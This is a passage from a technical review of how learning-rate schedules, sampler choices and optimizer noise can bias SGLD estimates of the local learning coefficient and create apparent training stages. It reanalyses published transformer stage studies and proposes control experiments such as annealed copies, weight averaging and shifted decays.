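However, the modified estimate describes the function that the network currently computes, not its distance from a solution to the training task. The estimate can also differ considerably from λ itself. Furman and Lau's networks had five inputs and five outputs. If the overall 5 × 5 matrix has full rank, all 25 of its entries constrain the weights and λ is exactly 12.5 under the modified loss. A network with random starting weights almost certainly has full rank from the beginning, although most of the patterns are very weak at first. The steps in the estimate therefore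 reflect weak patterns becoming strong enough for the sampler to detect, which is a real change in what the network computes but not a jump in λ.

### Rescaled weights and Adam-like samplers

λ stays the same under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates because such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which can't affect the exponent. But the sampler's step size and localisation both use distance in the original coordinates. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 1, measuring a weight in units ten times larger could change its contribution from 0.089 to 0.478. The same problem can arise when weights grow during training, as they do in a slingshot.

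Furman and Lau tested whether rescaling the weights changes the estimate in ReLU networks, where multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. The estimate stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude. But they had to adjust the sampler's step size in each layer by hand, using the known constant, because the sampler would otherwise have needed impractically small steps. The experiment therefore shows that estimates can be insensitive to rescaling, but not that they are when an ordinary sampler is used.

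Adaptive samplers choose the adjustment automatically, much as Adam does in training. In RMSProp-style SGLD, each weight has its own step size

εᵢ = ε/(√vᵢ + a)

where vᵢ is a running average of its squared gradients and a is a small constant. The sampler uses εᵢ in place of ε for both the gradient step and the random noise. If the step sizes were fixed, this would change only how quickly the sampler explores each direction, not its equilibrium distribution. Because they depend on recent gradients, the equilibrium can shift slightly.

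The sampler computes its own v, so it doesn't need the one from training. But its steps still depend on the size of the gradients, which changes as the network learns. If gradients shrink tenfold between two checkpoints, the steps grow almost tenfold at the same nominal ε. Keeping ε constant therefore doesn't guarantee that the sampler behaves the same way throughout a training run.

Elliott and colleagues used an adaptive version of SGLD to estimate the local learning coefficient, λ, for their agent in a grid. The estimate for the first stage was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 random seeds. They attribute the estimate's slow decline in the last stage to a change in how the weights represent the same behaviour. Since λ can't change gradually, the decline must come from something else that affects the estimate at a finite scale, such as falling curvature, even if λ also changed at some point.

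### Accuracy tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are useful for testing the estimator because a formula Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the lowest λ among their best-fitting solutions. Furman and Lau compared this value with SGLD estimates for hundreds of random networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and the two were close across the whole range. In a much smaller ReLU network, the SGLD estimates also matched those from a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and corrects for step-size errors.

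The estimates remained accurate when the checkpoint came from 50,000 steps of SGD instead of the known solution. This doesn't rule out displacement bias, because the training data contained no random errors. Without such errors, every example has zero gradient at a perfect solution, so SGD can settle there even at a constant learning rate. Tests with noisy data would be more relevant to language models, whose loss stays well above zero.

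Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, improved on this test by generating solutions for which they could calculate λ at the exact point being sampled. Some of these solutions were the most degenerate their network had, and others were more typical. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and adaptive versions modelled on RMSProp and Adam. On networks with around 1 to 100 million parameters, the adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Plain SGLD could give the right average, but only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged.

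The adaptive samplers were also better at ranking solutions by λ, and the ranking matters more than the exact values for finding stages. They ranked solutions well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values.

In networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate points but was accurate at typical ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated λ at typical points, but much less so at the most degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. Both errors tend to exaggerate the difference between highly degenerate and less degenerate solutions, so a real step in λ could look larger than it is.

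They also followed one attention head of a small language model through training. RMSProp-style SGLD produced similar curves at different step sizes, whereas plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. A practical check is to recompute the whole curve at several step sizes and see whether the apparent stages remain. This can expose sampler errors, but not a rise in the estimate caused by a lower noise floor, because that rise would appear at every suitable step size.

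## Two published sets of training stages read against their schedules

Bias in estimates of λ matters most when researchers use those estimates to divide training into stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) does this for two small transformers. One was trained at a constant learning rate. For the other, the rate rose during the first half of training and fell during the second, so the schedule could have shaped its stages.

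### How they placed the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of the step number. They put a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero. They also accepted a boundary where the slope was not zero but was below a chosen tolerance and smaller than at neighbouring checkpoints. They acknowledge that the result depends on the tolerance, the smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and whether the slope is computed against steps or their logarithm.

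These choices matter less at a peak or trough of the curve, which stays at the same checkpoint on any time axis. Four of the eight boundaries are peaks or troughs, at steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the first model and 40,000 and 320,000 in the second. At the other four, the estimate paused and then continued in the same direction, so a different tolerance could remove the boundary.

### Five stages at a constant learning rate

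The first model is a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, using AdamW at a constant learning rate of 0.001 with no scheduler.

| End of stage (step) | Change in test loss | Change in estimated λ | Main change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
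| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Some heads begin attending to the previous token |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

The last column comes from separate measurements of the model's outputs and internal structure. The model's predictions came closest to bigram statistics, which measure how often each token follows the current one, around step 900. Removing token position information barely changed the loss before that step but raised it afterwards. In the third and fourth stages, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. Two heads in the second layer then became induction heads, and the model got better at using earlier text.

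This is good evidence that the stages correspond to real changes in the model. The run had no learning-rate decay or warmup, so neither can explain the stages. Adam's state could still have affected their timing. With β₂ = 0.999, the first squared gradient had 41% as much weight as the newest one in Adam's average at step 900, so large early gradients could have shortened the steps throughout the first stage. Starting at the full learning rate could also have made early training unstable.

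A one-layer model matched bigram statistics most closely at step 900, the same step as the two-layer model. This doesn't show that the data alone set the timing, because both models used the same training recipe. Their estimates of λ behaved differently. In the one-layer model, the estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, and Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why. They suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the two-layer model's plateau at step 900 more prominent.

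The two-layer model also shows that induction heads can form without warmup. Qu and Liu found none in their constant-rate runs, but they stopped each run at an accumulated learning rate of 3. Hoogland and colleagues' model reached that value at step 3,000, while still in its second stage. Some of Qu and Liu's runs may therefore have been too short for induction heads to form, although the two studies used different models and data.

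### Five stages under a rising and falling rate

The second model has about 50,000 parameters and solves small regression problems. Each sequence contains pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four numbers and

y = t·x + noise

The vector t, called the task, is hidden and changes from one sequence to the next. To predict the next y, the model has to infer t from earlier pairs, which is a form of in-context learning.

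Training used Adam without weight decay and lasted 500,000 steps. The learning rate rose linearly to 0.003 at step 250,000 and then fell linearly. Hoogland and colleagues don't report the starting rate. The lower percentages in the table are based on an assumed starting rate of zero, and the higher ones on 1/25 of the peak, the default in PyTorch's OneCycleLR scheduler. For both, the final rate is assumed to be near zero.

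| End of stage (step) | Change in test loss | Change in estimated λ | Learning rate at the end, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.4–4% |
| 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | 16–19% |
| 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | 50–52% |
| 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | 72% |
| 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | near 0% |

In the first stage, the model learned to predict y = 0, the best guess without using the earlier pairs. In the second, it learned to use those pairs. In the third and fourth, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth.

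The largest fall in estimated λ, 44.1, came in the fourth stage, which includes the peak of the learning rate. A high learning rate tends to lower the estimate, so the schedule is a plausible cause. But the fourth stage takes up 39% of the run, so a peak placed at random would have a 39% chance of falling in it. Also, no stage boundary falls at step 250,000, the only point where the schedule changes direction. The coincidence is a reason to test the schedule's influence, but it doesn't show that the schedule caused the fall.

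Hoogland and colleagues found the same five stages with five random seeds, and the curves differed very little. The stages are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, all five runs used the same schedule, so it could still have influenced the stages.

### Could noise or curvature explain the falling estimate?

If a higher noise floor had lowered the estimate, most of the fall should have reversed when the learning rate came down. By about step 460,000, the rate had returned to its value at step 40,000. The estimate had fallen by 56.4 between steps 40,000 and 320,000, but it rose by only 3.56 in the last stage. Noise therefore probably explains little of the fall, unless λ was still falling late in training and hid the recovery. The test loss is also evidence against noise, because it fell by 0.07 in the third stage while the learning rate roughly tripled.

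A rising learning rate can reduce curvature, which could lower the estimate of λ for longer. Hoogland and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalues and the sum of all of them. Both measures began to fall around step 20,000, while the estimate of λ was still rising. They began to rise near step 120,000, when the learning rate was about half its peak and still increasing. If the stability limit had controlled them, we would expect them to fall until about step 250,000.

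The estimate of λ also kept falling after these measures of curvature began to rise, so the rise in curvature can't explain the drop. This doesn't completely rule out curvature bias, because both measures depend mostly on the steepest directions, while the estimator is most likely to miss directions with little curvature. Under Adam, ordinary sharpness can also rise while preconditioned sharpness stays at its limit.

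### Evidence that the regression model changed

The best evidence for a real change comes from the model's layer-normalisation weights. Layer normalisation rescales activations and multiplies each by a learned weight. In the third and fourth stages, many of these weights in the final normalisation layer shrank almost to zero, so the model's prediction depended on only a few of the 64 activations. The shrinkage later spread to other layers, especially the normalisation before the first attention layer. Training included no weight decay or dropout, so nothing in the loss explicitly favoured smaller weights.

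If a normalisation weight is zero, parameters that act only through it can change without affecting the output, so λ can fall. A fall of 56.4 equals the contribution of about 113 ordinary quadratic directions in a model with 51,717 parameters. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the collapse of these weights explains part of the fall, but acknowledge that their argument requires some weights to reach exactly zero.

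The model's behaviour changed too. Its predictions got worse for inputs with more than about three times the normal variance, mainly between steps 75,000 and 130,000. Performance on these inputs then stayed roughly constant in the last stage, even as the learning rate fell towards zero. If noise had made the predictions worse, we would expect them to improve then.

A real change can still depend on the schedule. The earlier valley with loss a²(b₁² + b₂²) is a simple model of the collapse, where a is a normalisation weight and b₁ and b₂ are parameters that act through it. SGD's noise pushes a towards zero at a speed proportional to the square of the learning rate. If the schedule starts at zero, about 6% of the summed squared learning rates fall in the third stage, 75% in the fourth and 19% in the fifth. This fits the large fall in the fourth stage, but not the small rise in the fifth, unless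 the collapse had already finished. The comparison is rough because the model trained with Adam, whose steps don't follow the same rule.

The free energy formula doesn't explain when the collapse happened. In the third and fourth stages, the loss and the estimate of λ both fell. If λ really fell, the later solution has the lower free energy at every sample size, apart from constant terms, so there is no critical sample size at which the posterior should switch. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theory of these stages an open problem. The schedule is therefore worth testing even if the change is real.

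They did train some related models with a peak rate of 0.01 instead of 0.003. These models also began by learning a prediction that ignored the earlier pairs, so that first step isn't specific to one peak rate. But the models had a slightly different architecture and trained on fixed sets of tasks, and the comparison doesn't show whether the later falls in λ depend on the peak rate.

### Schedules in later studies

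Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used a larger regression transformer with 2.65 million parameters. The learning rate rose linearly from zero to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps, then stayed constant for another 100,000. Each run drew its training sequences from a fixed set of between one and 32,768 tasks, except for one run that used a new task for every sequence.

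With 16 to 128 tasks, the model first approached ridge regression, which also works on new tasks, and then moved towards a solution specialised to its training tasks. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which the specialised solution has a lower loss but a higher λ. With 362 or more tasks, the model approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

All of these runs had the same schedule and the same initial weights, so the schedule alone can't explain why the number of tasks changed the outcome. This is stronger evidence for a real change than agreement among random seeds, because the experiment varied the number of tasks, which should affect the loss and λ of the competing solutions.

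The timing is harder to interpret. Carroll and colleagues located the turn away from ridge regression by finding the lowest loss on new tasks:

| Number of training tasks | Turning point (step) | Learning rate as a share of the peak | Equivalent steps at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 5% | 66 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 18% | 846 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 29% | 2,161 |

The last column divides the accumulated learning rate by the peak rate. With 128 tasks instead of 16, the turn comes after 5.7 times as many steps but 33 times as much accumulated learning rate, because all three turns come during warmup. The turns come in the same order on either axis, but a theory that predicts the size of the delay could match the data on only one of them.

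Carroll and colleagues estimated λ only for fully trained models, so they compared models at the same learning rate. But that rate was still at its peak, and displacement from a minimum could have lowered the estimates by different amounts across models. The estimate for specialised solutions unexpectedly stopped rising when the number of tasks exceeded 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that those models may not have fully learned the specialised solution.

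Elliott and colleagues varied two settings of their cheese-finding task: the discount rate, which determines how much less a later reward counts, and how often the cheese appeared at a random position instead of in the corner. They trained agents under twelve combinations, with 14 or 15 random seeds for each. A higher discount rate delayed the middle stage or made the agent skip it.

Each stage was identified by comparing the agent's movements with those of an ideal strategy, without using the loss or λ, which is strong evidence that the behaviour changed. At one combination of settings, the mean estimate of λ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The two settings affect the regret, so they can shift a Bayesian transition, but they also change the gradients that drive training. The shifts in timing therefore don't distinguish a Bayesian explanation from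 an optimizer-based one, and varying these settings doesn't test the effect of the learning-rate schedule.

George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and others (2025) extended the method by estimating λ for separate parts of a network. Applying this to the regression transformer could show whether the fall in λ comes from parameters connected to the collapsed weights, but not whether the same collapse would happen under another schedule.

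## Experiments that separate schedule effects from changes in the solution

Most published training stages come from runs with a single learning-rate schedule, so it's hard to tell how much the schedule shaped them. Researchers could find out by removing training noise from saved checkpoints before measuring them, or by repeating a run with a different schedule or optimizer. Working with saved checkpoints takes much less compute, so it's a sensible place to start.

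### Annealed copies

To make an annealed copy, the experimenter loads a checkpoint with its optimizer state and trains it briefly on a side branch while lowering the learning rate. The main run continues at its own learning rate. The experimenter then measures the copy's loss, estimated λ and behaviour. All copies should get the same number of steps, the same batches and the same final learning rate, because otherwise the annealing itself could make them differ.

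Annealing a checkpoint from a run at a constant learning rate can show the loss that a complete run of that length would have reached. The best evidence for this comes from Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. They trained language models with 33 to 360 million parameters, once per size, at a constant learning rate, then annealed checkpoints from three points in each run. The annealed models had almost the same loss as models trained from scratch on cosine schedules of matching length.

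In those experiments, annealing took up the last 20% of each training length. A study of training stages needs more checkpoints but can use shorter branches. Annealing 50 checkpoints from a 100,000-step run for 1,000 steps each adds 50% to the training compute.

The model also keeps learning during annealing. The law that Tissue and colleagues fitted predicts that lowering the learning rate from 0.0002 to zero over 1,000 steps, starting at step 20,000, reduces the loss by about 0.033, of which about 0.003 comes from continued learning. In *Through the River*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) limited this learning by starting their short decays at 0.0001, a tenth of the rate they used for AdamW. The loss of their 124-million-parameter model still dropped sharply, but noise in flatter directions takes longer to fade when the starting rate is low.

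A more serious problem is that annealing can cause the change one is looking for. In Li, Wei and Ma's experiment, the network learned to use the patch only after the learning rate fell. An annealed copy of an earlier checkpoint might therefore use the patch even though the checkpoint itself didn't. We can't tell from annealed copies alone whether a checkpoint already had an ability that noise was hiding.

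The choice of test data matters too. Dremov and colleagues found that before the learning-rate decay, their model did best on the training batches it had seen most recently, and that the decay changed this pattern. Testing on held-out data keeps researchers from mistaking such a shift for a new ability.

### Weight averaging

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints removes noise without further training. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explain why this resembles learning-rate decay. Each checkpoint is the sum of the starting weights and all updates so far, so early updates are in most of the checkpoints and the last ones are in only one. If checkpoint j has weight cⱼ in the average, the updates leading up to checkpoint i count with weight

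wᵢ = cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₖ

Averaging five checkpoints, numbered 0 to 4, with equal weights scales the updates between them by 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, much like a linear decay. Setting the weight of checkpoint j to cⱼ = wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁ imitates a different decay, where wⱼ is the desired scale of the update leading to checkpoint j. The derivation ignores the optimizer state and takes the updates as given, whereas a real decay would change the network's parameters and therefore its gradients.

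Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, had already tested this kind of match on an ImageNet classifier. They started side branches from several points in a run and compared them with averages of the main run's weights. A plain average performed about as well as a branch with linear decay, and an average of two checkpoints performed about as well as a branch at half the learning rate. But the two-checkpoint average and its matching branch were clearly apart in parameter space, though closer than two independently trained networks. Estimates of λ could therefore differ between them even when their losses match.

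In language models, how well averaging replaces a decay depends on the decay's length. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging greatly improved a constant-rate run but didn't quite match annealing. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (ByteDance, 2025) reports a closer match. The team split a run after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained one branch at a constant rate and the other with decay, each for 250 billion more tokens. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch scored higher on benchmarks than the decayed branch at first and about the same later.

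Tian and colleagues found that averaging had a mean benchmark score of 63.95, compared with 62.67 for decay. Both branches switched to the same high-quality data, so the constant-rate branch may have learned more from it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a model trained on 25 trillion tokens, found that averages scored 2 to 4 points above single checkpoints while the learning rate was constant, but that this advantage had largely disappeared by the end of the decay. In a smaller model, averaging beat a decay of about 500 billion tokens but not decays of 1 or 1.5 trillion. Averaging therefore seems to be a good substitute for short decays but a less reliable one for long decays.

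Averaging checkpoints mainly requires storage to keep them. *Nemotron 3 Super* estimates that using averages instead of separate decay runs to track progress could save about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16% of the compute.

An average also lags behind the current weights. In the earlier two-parameter valley at η = 0.1, averaging over 2,500 steps removes nearly all of the 0.0263 noise floor, but puts the model about 1,250 steps behind, which adds 0.0125 to the loss. Averaging over 6,000 steps adds 0.03, more than the noise it removes. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) reports this effect in a small language model near the end of decay. Replacing the last checkpoint with a full average of recent checkpoints worsened the loss by 0.0007 bits per byte, but moving it 40% of the way towards that average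 improved the loss by 0.0008.

Lag is most misleading near a stage boundary. Averaging checkpoints from both sides can mix two solutions and produce a network that resembles neither. The ByteDance researchers found that averaging widely spaced checkpoints early in training, when the weights were changing quickly, gave worse results than using a single checkpoint. It is safer to keep the averaging window short compared with the stages and entirely on one side of any suspected boundary.

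### Loss along the line between checkpoints

Another inexpensive test measures the loss at points on the straight line between two checkpoints:

w(a) = (1 − a)w₁ + aw₂, for a between 0 and 1

Measuring the loss along the straight line between two checkpoints' weights takes perhaps 20 evaluations and no training. Hägele et al. and Wen et al. both saw the loss fall steadily along the line from the start of a decay to its end. If the loss instead rises somewhere along the line, the two checkpoints may belong to different solutions.

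Noise can hide such a ridge, because the noise adds only about half as much to the loss at the midpoint as at either end. With a noise floor of 0.03, a ridge less than 0.015 high would not show up as a rise at the midpoint. Using annealed copies as the endpoints solves most of this problem.

A ridge in the loss can also appear between equivalent solutions. In the polygon autoencoder of Chen and colleagues, W and −W give the same outputs because the network uses only WᵀW, but halfway between them W is zero and the network ignores its input. λ can also change along a line of constant loss. In the earlier example with loss a²(b₁² + b₂²), the loss stays at zero from (1, 0, 0) to the origin, but λ falls from 1 to ½.

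Interpolation is therefore most useful as a quick check. If the loss falls smoothly along the path between checkpoints on either side of a learning-rate decay, training probably did not jump over a high ridge, but finding a ridge is only a reason to look more closely.

### Changing one part of the run

Checkpoint measurements can show what changed, but finding the cause usually requires another run. If the boundary comes late, new runs can branch from a checkpoint shortly before it. All branches should have the same starting weights, optimizer state and data order. If a change must apply from the start of training, the runs should share initial weights. One branch should change nothing, because small rounding differences on parallel hardware can make even runs with identical settings diverge.

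The simplest rerun keeps the learning rate constant past the point where the decay began. If the boundary still appears at the same step, the decay didn't cause it. If it disappears, lower noise might have caused the boundary, or the network might have needed the decay to learn something.

Changing the peak learning rate shows whether the boundary occurs at the same accumulated learning rate. It also changes both the noise floor and the stability limit, so it can't separate their effects. A larger batch helps separate them because it reduces noise but leaves the full-batch stability limit at 2/η.

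With Adam, however, changing the batch size also changes how much data its running averages cover. Doubling the batch means squaring β₁ and β₂ to keep that amount the same, so a β₂ of 0.95 becomes 0.9025. Dremov and colleagues found that large batches during the decay gave worse results than the original batch size when they made this adjustment, but better results when they didn't. A batch-size test should therefore include runs with and without the adjustment.

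Changing β₂ can show whether Adam's memory of past gradients sets the time of a boundary. If the boundary is a spike caused by a lagging v, lowering β₂ should move or remove it. The level of the loss is less informative than the timing, because Dremov and colleagues found that Adam's decay rates affected the final loss about as much as the shape of the learning-rate decay did.

Resetting the optimizer state is a more drastic version of this test and can itself cause a spike, so it needs a control reset at a quiet point in the run and a branch with a short warmup after the reset. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) suggests another reason to test the state. During a fast decay, momentum can still contain gradients from when the steps were larger. The paper offers this as motivation for its method, not as an established effect. With β₁ = 0.9, the old gradients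 fade within a few dozen steps, so this could matter mainly for optimizers with a much longer memory.

Switching optimizers changes too much to identify a cause. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) shows that the benefit of learning-rate decay depends on the optimizer. If gradient noise shrinks as the parameters approach the minimum, SGD can settle without decay, but methods that normalise their steps keep a noise floor until the learning rate falls. A boundary that appears only with Adam could therefore be a noise effect or a real difference in what the two optimizers learn, while one that appears with both SGD and Adam is stronger evidence that the cause lies in the task or the network.

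### Schedule-free training

Aaron Defazio and colleagues introduced an optimizer in 2024 that avoids a learning-rate decay by averaging weights during training. It keeps two sets of weights, z and x, and computes gradients at a point y between them:

yₜ = (1 − β)zₜ + βxₜ

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η·(update computed at yₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/(t + 1))xₜ + zₜ₊₁/(t + 1)

The final model is x. Here β is a momentum-like setting, not the inverse temperature. The learning rate stays constant after warmup, so scheduled decay cannot cause any stage boundary that appears later.

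Song and colleagues tested whether schedule-free AdamW leaves noise that learning-rate decay could remove. With well-chosen settings, neither decay nor further averaging improved x. With β set to 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.95, however, a short decay lowered the loss sharply. Hägele and colleagues also found the method sensitive to its momentum settings, and in one run the loss rose towards the end. A schedule-free run should therefore include a few annealed copies to check that little noise remains.

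A boundary that still appears under schedule-free training doesn't depend on learning-rate decay. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because averaging may have hidden it. At step 100,000, the averaged weights x move only a hundred-thousandth of the way towards the base iterate z per step, so an abrupt change in z can look gradual in x. Measuring the loss at y, where the gradients are computed, would also help because y responds faster.

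### A hypothetical test with shifted decay

A hypothetical run holds the learning rate constant until step 80,000, then decays it linearly to zero over 20,000 steps. Two reruns use the same initial weights and data order but start the same decay at steps 60,000 and 100,000. Each of the three runs has two stage boundaries, A and B.

| Decay starts at step | Boundary A | Boundary B |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 62,000 | 71,000 |
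| 80,000 | 82,000 | 68,000 |
| 100,000 | 102,000 | 68,000 |

A straight-line fit of boundary time against decay start has a slope of 1 for A and −0.075 for B, so only A follows the schedule.

B comes slightly later in the first run because the smaller steps slow progress. By step 68,000, the other two runs have taken 8,000 full-size steps since step 60,000. The early-decay run takes about 11,000 steps to accumulate the same learning rate. If B had required more than 10,000 full-size steps after step 60,000, it would never have appeared in that run, even though the decay does not cause B. A missing boundary therefore needs to be recorded separately rather than dropped from the regression.

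Only the run with the early decay tests B, since the other two are identical until step 80,000. A better design would start the decay at several points before a boundary and at least one after it.

The decay must also be the same length in every run. If it always took up the last 20% of training, a boundary at the end of the decay would have a slope of 1.25 instead of 1. Wen and colleagues advise against starting a decay shortly after a loss spike, because that can affect the result.

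The timing of data changes must also be independent of the decay. *Nemotron 3 Super* switched to higher-quality data after 80% of training, exactly when its learning rate began to fall. If every rerun moved the data switch along with the decay, either could produce a slope of 1. Keeping the data switch at a fixed step while moving the decay separates their effects.

### Seeds, smoothing and the expected curve

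Three runs give a slope but almost no information about its uncertainty. If the boundary time varies randomly by about 5,000 steps between runs, the slope from one set of three runs has a standard error of about 0.18. Repeating the set with different seeds and calculating one slope per seed gives a 95% interval of about ±0.44 with three seeds and ±0.22 with five. Five seeds, or 15 runs, are enough to tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0, but not to detect a small dependence on the schedule.

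Ousherovitch and Wang used a similar design, with the same initial weights and five different data orders, and compared runs within each order. They also fixed the strength of their averaging before the final test. The averaging improved the model by 0.00071 bits per byte, while the best setting in hindsight gave 0.00079, so choosing the setting afterwards would have exaggerated the benefit by about 12%.

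Stage boundaries need the same care. One can choose the smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and the tolerance for a flat slope on a pilot run, record them, and apply them unchanged to all the other runs. Smoothing that delays every boundary by the same amount doesn't change the slope, but using different settings for each run may change it.

An annealing law fitted to other schedules predicts the loss curve that the schedule alone would produce. In the example, one could fit the law to a constant-rate run and the run with decay at step 100,000, then predict the loss in the other two runs. If the loss at boundary A falls by 0.050 and the law predicts a fall of 0.047, with a typical error of 0.006, the difference of 0.003 is too small to suggest another cause.

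If the predicted drop comes entirely from noise, it can also raise the estimate of λ by up to 217 at nβ = 4,620. An observed rise of 200 would then not be evidence of a more complex solution, though even a perfect match with the prediction wouldn't rule out a new solution. A much larger rise would need another explanation, such as higher curvature or a real change in λ.

### Deciding whether the solution changed

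Boundary A follows the decay, so it is either noise-only or a real change that the decay causes or reveals. To find out, one can take checkpoints from the constant-rate run at steps 40,000, 50,000 and 59,000, and make an annealed copy and a weight average at each. One can then test these for any ability that the network has after boundary A but that the raw checkpoints before it appear to lack.

If the annealed copies and the averages have this ability at all three points, the network already had it and noise was hiding it, so the boundary is probably noise-only. If both show the ability at 50,000 and 59,000 but not at 40,000, the network changed during the constant phase, and the decay only made the change visible.

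If all the annealed copies have the ability but none of the averages do, the decay probably caused the network to learn it, which would make this a schedule-induced change. The conclusion is weaker if averaging removes less noise than annealing, so the two should first reach a similar loss on examples that don't involve the ability.

A good behavioural test measures something the old solution can't do, such as classifying images that contain only the patch, as in Li, Wei and Ma's experiment. It should use a continuous score as well as accuracy, because a small reduction in noise can push many answers past a threshold at once.

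A more direct approach is to measure the mechanism inside the network, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. In a language model, one could remove induction heads, measure how much worse the model gets at using earlier text, and compare this with the effect of removing the same number of other heads. If removing induction heads has the same effect in annealed copies from before and after the boundary, the boundary is unlikely to mark a change in that mechanism.

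Neither kind of test can detect a change between solutions that compute the same function in the same way but differ in λ. Detecting one requires estimating λ on annealed copies, at several sampler step sizes and values of nβ. The copies' curvature also matters, because annealing removes noise but can make the surrounding valley steeper.

### Predictions for each control

The table gives the most likely result for each mechanism. "Slope" means the slope of boundary time against the start of the decay.

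| Mechanism | Slope | Annealed copies before and after | Larger batch | Changed β₂ or reset state | Behaviour and circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower noise floor | Near 1 | Nearly the same | Smaller drop in loss | Similar timing | No lasting change |
| Sharpness limit | Near 1 if a rate change triggers it | Curvature may differ | Full-batch limit stays the same | Timing can change under Adam | May change after a catapult |
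| Lagging v | No fixed value | Usually the same after recovery | Timing can change | Spike moves or disappears | Often unchanged |
| Travel along a valley | Near 0 or slightly negative | Gradual difference | Little effect on a sloping floor; slower noise-driven drift | Speed can change | Gradual change, if any |
| Schedule-induced change | Near 1 | Both may have the new solution | Can trigger or prevent it | Depends on the trigger | Clear change |
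| Schedule-independent change | Near 0 or slightly negative | Clear difference | Timing can change | Timing can change | Clear change |

No single column is enough to tell the explanations apart. For example, a lower noise floor and a schedule-induced change both give a slope near 1, and annealed copies can look alike in both cases, but weight averages and circuit measurements separate them. For a boundary early in training, one would vary the length of warmup instead of the start of decay, and compare the runs by accumulated learning rate.

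### Evidence for a Bayesian transition

Even if a boundary passes every control, we have learned only that training moved the network to a different solution. The controls vary the optimizer, schedule and noise, but don't test where the posterior has most of its mass. Training can move the network from one solution to another without the posterior switching between them, for instance if the later solution has the lower free energy at every sample size.

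A first check is to measure the loss and λ of both solutions and calculate where their free energies cross. Suppose the new solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a λ 20 higher. Ignoring constant terms, the free energies cross at n ≈ 19,800. If the difference in λ could be anywhere from 15 to 25, the crossing could fall between about 14,400 and 25,400. The constant terms can move it further, as they did in the polygon autoencoder.

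Stronger evidence comes from sampling the posterior at several sample sizes around the predicted crossing and checking that most of its mass moves from one region to the other. The usual sampler for λ can't do this because it stays near one checkpoint and doesn't measure the other region's probability. The test requires either a sampler that can move between the regions or a separate estimate of each region's free energy. Neither is practical yet for large networks.

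### Controls in published stage studies

Chen and colleagues came closest to a complete test because they used a constant learning rate and sampled the posterior. But the transition they checked most carefully, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, never occurred in training.

Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model at a constant learning rate, so decay can't explain its stages. But they trained their regression model under only one schedule. Carroll and colleagues and Elliott and colleagues varied the task, which doesn't test the effect of the schedule.

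Other researchers have used some of the remaining controls for different purposes. Qu and Liu varied the learning rate and warmup for induction heads, Bai and colleagues changed β₂ and δ to remove loss spikes, and *the slingshot helps with learning* reset AdamW's state and estimated λ in an example run. No published stage study appears to shift the decay, estimate λ on annealed copies throughout training, or compare its boundaries with the prediction of an annealing law.

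The regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues would be a good place to begin because it is small. Its learning rate originally peaked at step 250,000, and its largest fall in estimated λ ended at step 320,000. Retraining it with the peak at step 150,000 and at step 350,000, using five seeds for each, would show whether the end of that fall moves too.
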